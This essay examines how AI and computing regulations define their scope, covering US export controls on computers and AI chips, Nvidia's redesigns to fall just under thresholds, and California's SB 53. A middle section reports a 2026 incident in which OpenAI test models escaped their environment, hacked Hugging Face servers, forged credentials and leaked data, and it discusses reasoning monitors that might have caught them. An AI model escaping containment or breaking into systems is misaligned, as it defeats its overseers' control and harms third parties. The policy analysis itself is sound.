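It is too early to know how well the EU AI Act's mix of listed uses and a compute threshold will work. American export law has combined technical limits with rules about buyers and uses since the 1990s, first for computers and then for AI chips, so there is a long record of how each kind of rule fails.

Export law requires companies to get a government licence before selling certain goods abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles licences for goods with both civilian and military uses.

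### What the seller has to know

An item-based control covers goods because of their technical features. BIS publishes a list of these features. A seller compares its product with the list and then looks up the destination country. The seller only has to know what it is selling and where the product is going, and a customs officer can check both at the border.

An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the product, and an end-user control depends on who the buyer is. A computer that normally needs no export licence may need one if it is going to a missile programme.

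These controls generally apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of the forbidden use or user. Under the American regulations, a seller has knowledge if they are aware that such a use or user is highly probable, or if they deliberately avoid finding out. For example, if a bakery orders a supercomputer, the seller can't ship it without asking questions and later plead ignorance. But a careful seller can still be deceived, so a missile programme could get the computer even though the seller did nothing wrong.

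BIS can also tell a company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular product or customer. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, because the company can no longer claim it didn't know.

### The computer limit and why it kept rising

In 1992 the Commerce Department required a licence to export any computer above 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials calculated a computer's MTOPS from its design. Only a few supercomputers existed then, almost all of them American. The department raised the limit to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994, and in 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, while exports to countries such as Iran and North Korea were practically forbidden. China, Russia and India were in Tier 3. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report written for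 Congress, lists the following changes to the Tier 3 limits.

| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The 2002 limit was nearly 1,000 times the 1992 limit, which works out at almost one doubling a year.

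The government had little choice but to raise the limit. By 2004 new desktop computers reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 limits a company would have needed a licence to sell many ordinary office machines to a Chinese school. The 2002 increase was reportedly a response to Intel's Itanium processor, because a popular server with 32 of them reached 190,000 MTOPS. A 1995 Stanford study for the government had already concluded that controlling computers below 7,000 MTOPS would cost too much and become less and less effective, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

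But the faster computers still had military uses. In *Export Controls*, Johnson (2000), a GAO official, told a Senate committee that engineers had designed the Joint Strike Fighter on machines with 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, which military buyers in China could by then import without a licence. The President acknowledged in his 1999 report to Congress that computers in the newly freed range had important military uses, including anti-submarine warfare, but argued that they were too widely available to control. Johnson added that the government had relied on manufacturers' predictions about their next mass-produced processors, not on actual sales.

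A low performance limit on computers therefore burdened ordinary trade, but raising it allowed the export of machines that could help design weapons. Both problems worsened as cheap computers got faster, because the computing power needed to design a given aircraft or submarine did not increase.

Buyers could also get around the limit by connecting many small computers. In August 2000 the limit for Tier 3 countries was 28,000 MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that people had already built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that needed no licence, and it included a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory said that running a cluster was harder than building one, because without a vendor's software someone had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand. GAO still called controls on individual machines ineffective.

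### A better measure with the same weakness

MTOPS was also a poor measure of the machines it did cover. BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the formula included operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had become good at because video and sound need them. This could overstate a computer's scientific performance by up to a factor of two. The formula arguably also understated the performance of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and mattered more for national security.

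The new measure, adjusted peak performance, included only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. It multiplied the peak rate by 0.9 for vector processors and by 0.3 for others, and the result was in weighted teraflops (WT). The government set the limit at 0.75 WT. For two machines that could each do 2 trillion such operations a second, the results would be:

vector machine: 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 WT, so it needs a licence

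ordinary cluster: 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 WT, so it doesn't

This change improved how computers were ranked, but it gave the government no basis for choosing the limit. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that officials could not document why they had chosen 0.75 rather than another figure. Since 2002, Commerce had licensed 29 computers for export with extensive conditions, and 28 of them would now need no licence, even for China or Russia. The Defense Department replied that listing every military use of such computers was impractical because the technology changed so fast.

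BIS later raised the new limit as well. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's control list uses the same measure, and its limit is now 70 WT, about 93 times the 2006 figure.

### Civilian and military buyers

From 1996 to 2000 the computer rules also depended on the buyer. Without a licence, a company could sell a 5,000-MTOPS computer to a Chinese bank but not to a Chinese weapons laboratory. The type of buyer was closer to the government's concern than processing speed was, and the distinction did not become obsolete as computers got faster.

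The controls required information that exporters often didn't have. Sellers had to decide whether a customer was civilian or military, which GAO considered especially difficult in China, where many state-owned companies had close ties to the armed forces. Exporters also had to report who bought their faster computers, but they submitted incomplete records.

McLoughlin and Fergusson describe two cases in which computers reached military laboratories. After the United States refused several exports for nuclear purposes, Russia reportedly evaded the licence rules and installed 16 IBM computers at Sarov, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. The United States wanted them back, but after two years of negotiation Russia instead moved them to a new commercial computing centre in the same town. In 1997, a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a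 licence, and it turned up at a military research institute in Changsha, China. That computer was returned to the United States.

Inspections after delivery were supposed to catch such cases. China allowed none before 1998, and in January 2002 the United States had a backlog of about 700. Johnson pointed out that an inspection could confirm where a computer was but, as usually conducted, could not verify what people did with it.

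The government ended the distinction between civilian and military buyers in August 2000 and applied one performance limit to both.

### Limits on AI chips

In October 2022 BIS introduced a new set of performance limits aimed at the chips used to train AI. The main measure is now called total processing performance (TPP). It multiplies the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

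312 × 16 = 4,992

A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Including the bit length stops a company from improving the score merely by using shorter numbers. The A100 does 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 624 × 8, or 4,992, which was above the limit of 4,800.

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. This speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its connection slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The A800's TPP was still 4,992, but it needed no licence. Nvidia made a similar version of its newer H100.

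BIS closed this gap a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The revised rule dropped the test of connection speed and covered any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covered some smaller chips according to their performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The A100's area is 826 square millimetres:

4,992 / 826 ≈ 6.0

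If Nvidia had cut the A100 design in half, each half would have had a TPP of only 2,496, but its density would still have been 6.0. The rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so the halves would have needed licences too. The density threshold partly addressed the clustering problem that had made the MTOPS limits ineffective.

A lower band of the rule started at a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,400, or at a performance density of 3.2 for chips with a TPP above 1,600. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was just under both thresholds.

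| Nvidia chip | TPP | Performance density | Connection speed (gigabytes a second) | Above the 2022 limits? | Above the 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

The H20 had fast memory, which is very important for running a trained model, but neither TPP nor density measures memory speed. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to export the H20 anyway, and that summer it agreed to grant them.

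The limits still restricted what Chinese buyers could get after Nvidia redesigned its chips. The A800 had slower connections, and the H20 had under half the A100's processing performance. But Nvidia knew from the limits exactly how good a chip it could sell, and engineers can design for any limit that a seller can check against a data sheet. BIS took a year to respond to the first redesign.

The licensing policy can change while the performance limits stay the same. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips bound for China and Macau. One condition caps a product's total shipments to China and Macau at half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.

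Meanwhile, a chip's destination became a less reliable guide to who would use it. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell these chips to any company headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, even if the company's office is in Paris. BIS confirmed this in May 2026 in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the confirmation was needed because companies had become confused after the government stopped enforcing a later rule.

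### Controlling the model itself

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025. It would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with countries sorted into tiers as in 1996. The rule, published as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), also added the first export control on model weights, a model's trained parameters. This control covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if they were closed, meaning that their developers keep the weights private.

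The rule combined an item-based control with a compute threshold, and exempted any model with published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the weights control largely symbolic because the exemption covers every open-weight model, including Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. The exemption makes some sense, because an export licence has no effect on a file that anyone can download. But it also meant that the control could at most have stopped theft or private transfers of weights, and that a developer could have avoided it entirely by publishing the weights.

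The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. BIS formally repealed most of the rule, including the weights control, in November 2026. The control therefore has no enforcement record. According to McCandlish, Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the control would not have covered them.

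In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic in an "is informed" letter that it needed a licence to export two named models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, Americans included (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

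Naming the models avoided the problems with thresholds, because developers could not redesign a model to avoid the controls and nobody had to count operations. The rule about users was difficult because it required information that Anthropic did not have. The government later lifted the controls, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Open or Closed*, which describes them as the first to treat a frontier model as a controlled item.

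Lawyers also doubted that the order had a legal basis. When someone abroad queries an Anthropic model, the weights stay on the company's servers and only the answer crosses the border. An essay in the Harvard Law Review calls it unsettled whether this is an export. An article in Lawfare considers it far from clear that remote use of a model is an export, although some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. Just Security points out that export law was built for transfers of fixed information between known parties. A chatbot, however, writes new answers for strangers.

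### Renting chips from abroad

BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent one in a data centre abroad and train a model on it remotely.

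An interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if all of the following are true:

- The chips are above the performance limits in the control list.
- The seller knows at the time of the sale that they will go into a data centre serving companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China.
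- The data centre provides those companies with more than 12 million TPP in total.

Suppose a Norwegian data-centre operator buys 3,000 Nvidia H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to the Oslo office of a Shenzhen company. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 989 by 16 gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. The 1,000 chips have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, which is over the threshold, so the seller needs a licence if it knows about the plan. If the operator planned to rent out only 700, their combined TPP would be about 11.1 million, which is under the threshold.

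The threshold also implies a limit on training. On 16-bit numbers, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations a second. At that rate, with the chips at full speed all the time, a training run would take:

10²⁵ operations: 10²⁵ / (7.5 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 13 million seconds, or about five months

10²⁶ operations: about four years

A Chinese company with computing power just below the threshold could still train a fairly large model, but it would have trouble keeping up with the leading laboratories. It could also answer many users' questions or run many agents, because those jobs don't need all the chips to work on one problem. For the same reason, it could spread this work over several data centres. The rule adds together the computing power of "linked" centres, which share resources and balance work as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider sending BIS comments on the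 threshold and on how the rule combines centres.

If the Norwegian operator had no Chinese customers when it bought the chips but gained some a year later, the change of use would need a licence. The rule applies to whoever has the chips by then, even if they took no part in the original sale. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

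This is an end-use control, but it relies heavily on chip thresholds. A data centre with 10,000 chips of 1,500 TPP each could supply a Shenzhen company with 15 million TPP, and the rule would not apply, because those chips fall below the control list's limits. Using so many weak chips would be clumsy and expensive, as clusters were in 2000, but legal. The 12 million figure will also become outdated. It equals about 2,400 A100s or 760 H100s, but would equal only 76 chips ten times as fast as the H100. As with training-compute thresholds, better algorithms are a reason to lower the figure, and cheaper chips are a reason to raise it.

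Controlling access at the data centre has a clear advantage over the computer rules of the 1990s. The United States could not easily retrieve a machine from Sarov, but a cloud company can disconnect a customer in minutes and has records of the customer's computing use. However, the operator has to know who owns its customers. If the Shenzhen company rented through a Norwegian firm with a Norwegian director, the operator might never learn of the connection, just as exporters in the 1990s struggled to tell a Chinese civilian company from a military one. The definition of knowledge discourages operators from ignoring obvious signs, but it doesn't help them detect well-hidden ownership.

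In addition to the end-use control, the same BIS rule requires licences for covered chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for buyers that have American headquarters. A seller can check a destination more easily than a customer's plans. But an honest Brazilian hospital or university must also wait for a licence.

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen another agency write a BIS rule.

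### Open weights

Controls on chips and data centres apply before a model is finished, or while someone runs it on rented hardware. Once a developer has published the weights, little is left to control. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, and that independent measures place the model within one generation of the best American models. Anyone can now copy the weights, run the model on their own machines and train it further.

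An item-based control would fail here because there is no shipment to stop. An end-use control could still forbid using the model for cyberattacks, but Moonshot can't see who downloaded it or what they do with it, and American export officials have little power over a Chinese company's website. Khawam argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The obvious ones for open-weight models are the chips used for training and the data centres that rent them out.

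Some critics think even those controls have failed. An article in Lawfare argues that three years of restrictions on chips and lithography created no lasting gap and that China's lag narrowed. It reports that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. A more moderate view, in Just Security, is that controls can gain time and still impose real costs in chip-making equipment, but can't decide who leads in AI when people around the world share and adapt open models.

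The narrowing gap is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenRouter's figures show which models its users choose, and many may choose Chinese models because they are cheap. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the chip limits. Throughout those three years, Chinese companies could also legally rent abroad many of the chips they could not import, so the record shows what happens when a government controls the sale of chips but not their use.

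## The 2026 Hugging Face break-in and California's SB 53

The weak points of export controls took years to appear, but California's SB 53 had been in force for only about half a year when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's computers. The state concluded that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It had left out some of the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the most the models could do, and it had tried to keep the models off the internet. The models got online anyway. Without human direction, they searched other companies' systems for answers to the test, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and obtained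 credentials and a limited amount of private data.

An internal OpenAI research model carried out most of the break-in. In a 28 July update to its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release that model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, also took part and copied some private test data into a public dataset. The models used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services, and broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal.

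The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and disclosed it the next day.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published in November, refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

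### Whom and what SB 53 covers

The scope of SB 53 depends on three linked definitions. The archive of AI laws that holds AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the full text:

- A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
- A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to.
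- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the Office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models.

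Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

OpenAI's revenue is many times $500 million, so it is a large frontier developer if it has trained any model with more than 10²⁶ operations. But its duties apply to its frontier models, and a covered company can own many models below the threshold.

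### Which clause kept the event out

The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Critical safety incident | What fits the July events | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and a person dies or is injured | Nothing in OpenAI's account | No stolen weights and no injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | A cyberattack that no person directed | Far too little harm |
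| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or is injured | The models escaped their test environment | No injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The models got around OpenAI's controls | Open to argument |

The clause on deception is the closest fit because it is the only one that requires no actual harm. Breaking through a control isn't necessarily deceptive, but some of the agents forged administrator credentials, which is close to impersonating someone.

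The clause also excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to bring out hacking against practice targets, not to see whether the models would escape, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. It is even less likely to apply to an episode in May, when agents got onto the internet without permission during training.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. A lawyer for the state could quote OpenAI, which called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that its models were reaching abilities that "could allow for real loss of control". OpenAI could answer that the agents were only trying to get the solutions to a test, and that stealing a dataset falls far short of causing $1 billion of damage.

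*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold. This reading is defensible because three of the four clauses require serious harm, and nearly every step in applying the fourth is open to dispute.

The compute threshold may also have excluded the incident. OpenAI describes its internal model only as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol and gives no number of operations, and McCandlish's figures for Claude show that even a leading model can be below 10²⁶. If the internal model was below the threshold, SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report anything the model did, though the law encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

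A model can also be below the threshold only because its training isn't finished. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations on pre-training and plans another 5 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. The planned total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, so the developer is a frontier developer from the start. If it tests the model after 2 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning, training has used only 9 × 10²⁵, and under a literal reading of the law the model is not yet a frontier model. An incident during that test might not be reportable, although the same incident a few weeks later would be.

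OpenAI's proposals for changing the law suggest another explanation, that SB 53 did not reach models still in training or evaluation, but the law's text only partly supports this. Developers have to publish a report on a model only when they release it, but the definition of catastrophic risk includes a model's development and internal use. The state's form for reporting incidents must also ask whether the incident involved internal use. So the incident was not excluded simply because one model was unreleased, and the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already been released. The requirement of actual harm would have excluded most of what happened even if both models had been released and trained with well over 10²⁶ operations.

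The legislature added some of these limits late. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly in September 2025 describes amendments that narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, excluded models below the compute threshold, and raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. Without the first two changes, the state would probably have had a much better case for demanding a report.

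State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that choosing the narrower law was a mistake. But SB 1047 also had a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, plus a training-cost test, so it would not have covered the internal model either if that model was below 10²⁶.

The gap matters because SB 53 is mainly a way for the state to learn about AI risks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, explains that the law is meant to give legislators evidence before they decide on stricter rules. A break-in that caused modest damage is very useful evidence because it shows how safeguards fail before anybody dies. Under a definition that mostly requires deaths, the state depends on companies to report such cases voluntarily, as OpenAI did.

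### Proposed repairs

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but on 21 August it asked California that the law "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI wants developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. According to Constantin, it would define such incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

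This wording would cover the break-in at Hugging Face, where the models did both things. It fits some of the other episodes less well. The models used one of the four outside accounts to relay traffic and another to store data, and neither use necessarily exposes anything confidential. A company could also argue that logging in with a password someone left on a public website doesn't bypass a security control. The unauthorised internet access in May took place through OpenAI's own systems, so the state might not have learned of it until the agents reached another company.

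The proposal also refers to frontier models, so the 10²⁶ threshold would remain unless the legislature changed the definition of that term. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. If developers can build them with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the amended law would not cover the same kind of break-in by another company's model.

California's government proposed broader changes on 18 November in a report called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Governor Newsom had commissioned. The announcement by the Governor of California lists these recommendations:

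- The state should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent safety testing during training, development and deployment.
- Companies should report more kinds of incident and have a verified way to shut down their models, and the state should be able to order a shutdown in an emergency.
- The state should be able to cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

None of these recommendations mentions a compute threshold. Standards for "all AI companies" would cover the internal model whatever its size, and the team of 30 with a cheap hacking model that most federal bills would miss. But taken literally, they would also require independent testing from a start-up that sells photo-sorting software. SB 53's requirements are light, so exempting most companies makes little difference to them. Mandatory testing and shutdown orders are much more burdensome, and a legislature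 that wants them will need some way to exclude harmless systems.

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would work with the legislature on the recommendations from January 2027 (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department must consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the definitions are, and whether outsiders can verify them. These criteria favour definitions based on compute over definitions based on test results.

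The required review doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident. Even if the Department recommended a much lower compute threshold and the legislature adopted it, a developer might still not have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

### How a rule on tool calls would have worked

The models acted through tool calls that nobody approved. A rule covering systems that make tool calls would have applied to both models regardless of their training compute, their test scores or the damage they caused.

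That depends on how the legislature wrote the rule. If it covered only the tools a company had authorised, it would have covered OpenAI's test environment but not the internet access, which OpenAI had not authorised. The grid adviser described earlier, which finds a password and logs into the control software, raises the same problem. A rule could avoid it by covering whatever a system does, including through access it obtained for itself.

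A rule limited to products on the market would have missed the internal model. It might also have covered the safer way of running a model and missed the more dangerous one. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of hacking test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. Those instructions and software caused the drop, and a compute threshold does not account for them.

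Grading systems by what they can reach works for circuit breakers but would have been misleading here. OpenAI had checked its test environment and thought it was highly isolated, but the models found flaws that nobody knew about. An inspector relying on the declared connections would have graded the environment low-risk. For a model that is good at breaking into computers, the grade should therefore also depend on its measured ability, since that determines how far the declared limits can be relied on.

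A tool-call rule would have been most useful if applied to the software that runs the requests, because OpenAI controlled that software. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for, but the estimate suggests that a duty to monitor internal tests could have prevented the break-in. Checks by the receiving service helped less, because Hugging Face stopped the agents only after they were inside.

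A legislature could also require a developer or deployer to tell the state whenever its AI system entered someone else's computer system without permission, regardless of the size of the model, whether it was on sale, or how much harm it did. This would cover the break-ins at Hugging Face and Modal and the four other accounts, and nobody would have to estimate a catastrophic risk. It would also produce reports about trivial cases, such as a coding assistant that used an old password, and officials would have to sort through them. The Carnegie report names sorting incident information as one of the important early choices in carrying out SB 53.

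Reporting would still depend on the company recognising what it had found. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to agents moving through its network, and the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. Even if the law had covered escapes within a developer's own network, and OpenAI had treated that alert as the discovery of an incident, SB 53's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, a day after the agents started running code on Hugging Face's servers.

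## Which kind of scope lasts longer

SB 53 was less than a year old when OpenAI and the California governor's report both called for changes to it. Few AI laws are old enough to show how their scope rules age. But lawyers have complained since the early railways that technology changes faster than the law, and scholars have studied many older rules that went out of date.

*A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change* (Salvador, 2026) reviews 62 works that describe some legal rule as obsolete. In nearly every case, a change in circumstances had undermined an assumption behind the rule. New York, for example, requires drivers to keep at least one hand on the wheel, which makes little sense in a car that drives itself. Salvador found that rules decay in four ways. People may stop obeying a rule, as many did with copyright once the internet made copying easy. They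 may obey it without producing the result lawmakers wanted. The rule may also lose its purpose or start to do harm. An old doctrine that gave landowners the air above their land "up to the heavens", for example, would have let them sue over passing aeroplanes if American courts had not abandoned it.

### Why rules about techniques go out of date

In 1992 the US Congress passed a law on home copying of music, expecting digital tape recorders to become common in homes. Its detailed rules made buyers of digital recording equipment pay royalties as part of the price, but few people bought the tape recorders. The law's definition of a digital music recording also left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, the court held that the law did not apply because the Rio copied music only from hard drives. *The Governance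 Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, uses this case to show that a badly chosen proxy can completely defeat a law.

Surveillance law has similar gaps. *Accountability for Domestic Silent Video Surveillance and Future Technologies* (2025) points out that courts have read the main American wiretapping statute as covering only sound, so police can use silent video cameras in a home without meeting its requirements. Congress passed a separate law on electronic communications in 1986, when people dialled up to download messages to their own computers. According to Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026), Congress expected it to need updating after a decade or two. Forty years after the law passed, *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence* (Cooper, 2026) still called for technology-neutral rules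 to close the gaps.

A technology-neutral rule regulates what people do, whatever tool they use. Bennett Moses observes in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* that killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a new device. A neutral rule is harder to write for a risk that comes from the technology itself.

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, gives the example of a law that requires anti-lock brakes in every car. The law would be unfair to a company whose different braking system works just as well, so legislators could instead require cars to stop within a certain distance on a wet road. But somebody might invent a car that stops slowly and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. Legislators could keep making the rule more general until it covered every possible invention, but it would then read "All must act so as to preserve human life", which would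 give a car maker no guidance. Bennett Moses recommends writing the law at the most general level that still guides behaviour and letting an agency fill in the details, because an agency can usually change them faster than a legislature can. She also relied on American courts deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, which the Supreme Court told them in 2024 to stop doing.

Neutral wording can also cover too much. An American law against computer crime forbids accessing a computer "without authorization", which mentions no particular technique. Read literally, it would make it a crime to share a password with a spouse or look at social media at work. Prosecutors charged several people under broad readings of the law before courts narrowed it. For the same reason, a duty to report every time an AI system enters someone else's computer without permission would need to define permission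 carefully.

*Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (Greenberg, 2016), as summarised in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing* (Linford, 2016), makes a broader criticism. American copyright law covers works in any medium "now known or later developed", so it applies automatically to inventions whose costs and benefits Congress never considered. Greenberg argues that this favours established businesses and leaves inventors unsure of their position. It also leaves a lot to judges. Napster, Aimster and Grokster all let people download music without paying, but courts found different legal grounds against each, partly because the systems worked differently.

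Greenberg would replace the general wording with a list of specific technologies, which an expert agency would help to update. Linford agrees with most of the criticism but doubts the remedy, because judges would then have to decide which of many narrow categories fits a new invention. Paul Ohm argued against neutral surveillance laws in the *Texas Law Review*'s 2010 symposium. Linford acknowledges that a specific law has the advantage of forcing legislators to reconsider the subject when the technology changes.

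A compute threshold names no product or company, but it involves a choice like the ones Greenberg criticises, because it counts an operation in pre-training the same as one in reinforcement learning, which may add far more ability. A pathway rule also involves a choice, because it treats a person's approval as a safeguard even when that person isn't paying attention.

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) studies a related choice. A rule settles the details in advance, for example by listing the chemicals that nobody may pour into a river. A standard, such as a ban on releasing "hazardous" substances, leaves a court to settle them afterwards. Kaplow explains that rules usually take more work to write, while standards take more work to follow and apply. Rules are therefore worth the effort when many people often face the same situation.

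Detailed rules can change often, though people often assume that rules are rigid and standards adapt. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, points out that tax and environmental law contain many detailed rules that governments keep revising. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations can therefore last if somebody is allowed and willing to change it. Kaplow also notes that precise rules can help people who want to avoid them, as with tax evasion. Nvidia's redesign of its chips to fall below export-control thresholds is another example.

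### The case for pathways

The argument that pathway rules will last has four premises:

1. Law is ultimately concerned with effects on people and property.
2. An AI output can have an effect only through a device, through other software or through a person.
3. These routes change more slowly than the compute needed for a given ability.
4. Regulators can see the routes and control them.

The premise about effects is true of most law, but that doesn't mean a law should wait for the effect. If a model helps someone release a deadly disease, a rule that applies only when people fall ill comes too late. SB 53 came close to this mistake by requiring death or injury in most of its definitions of a reportable incident. A defender of pathway rules can reply that the duty should begin when somebody connects the system to whatever it will control. A grid operator, for example, would have to file its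 plans months before a model switched any breakers. That answers the objection for machinery and payments, but models still need to be tested before release for whether they give advice on making weapons.

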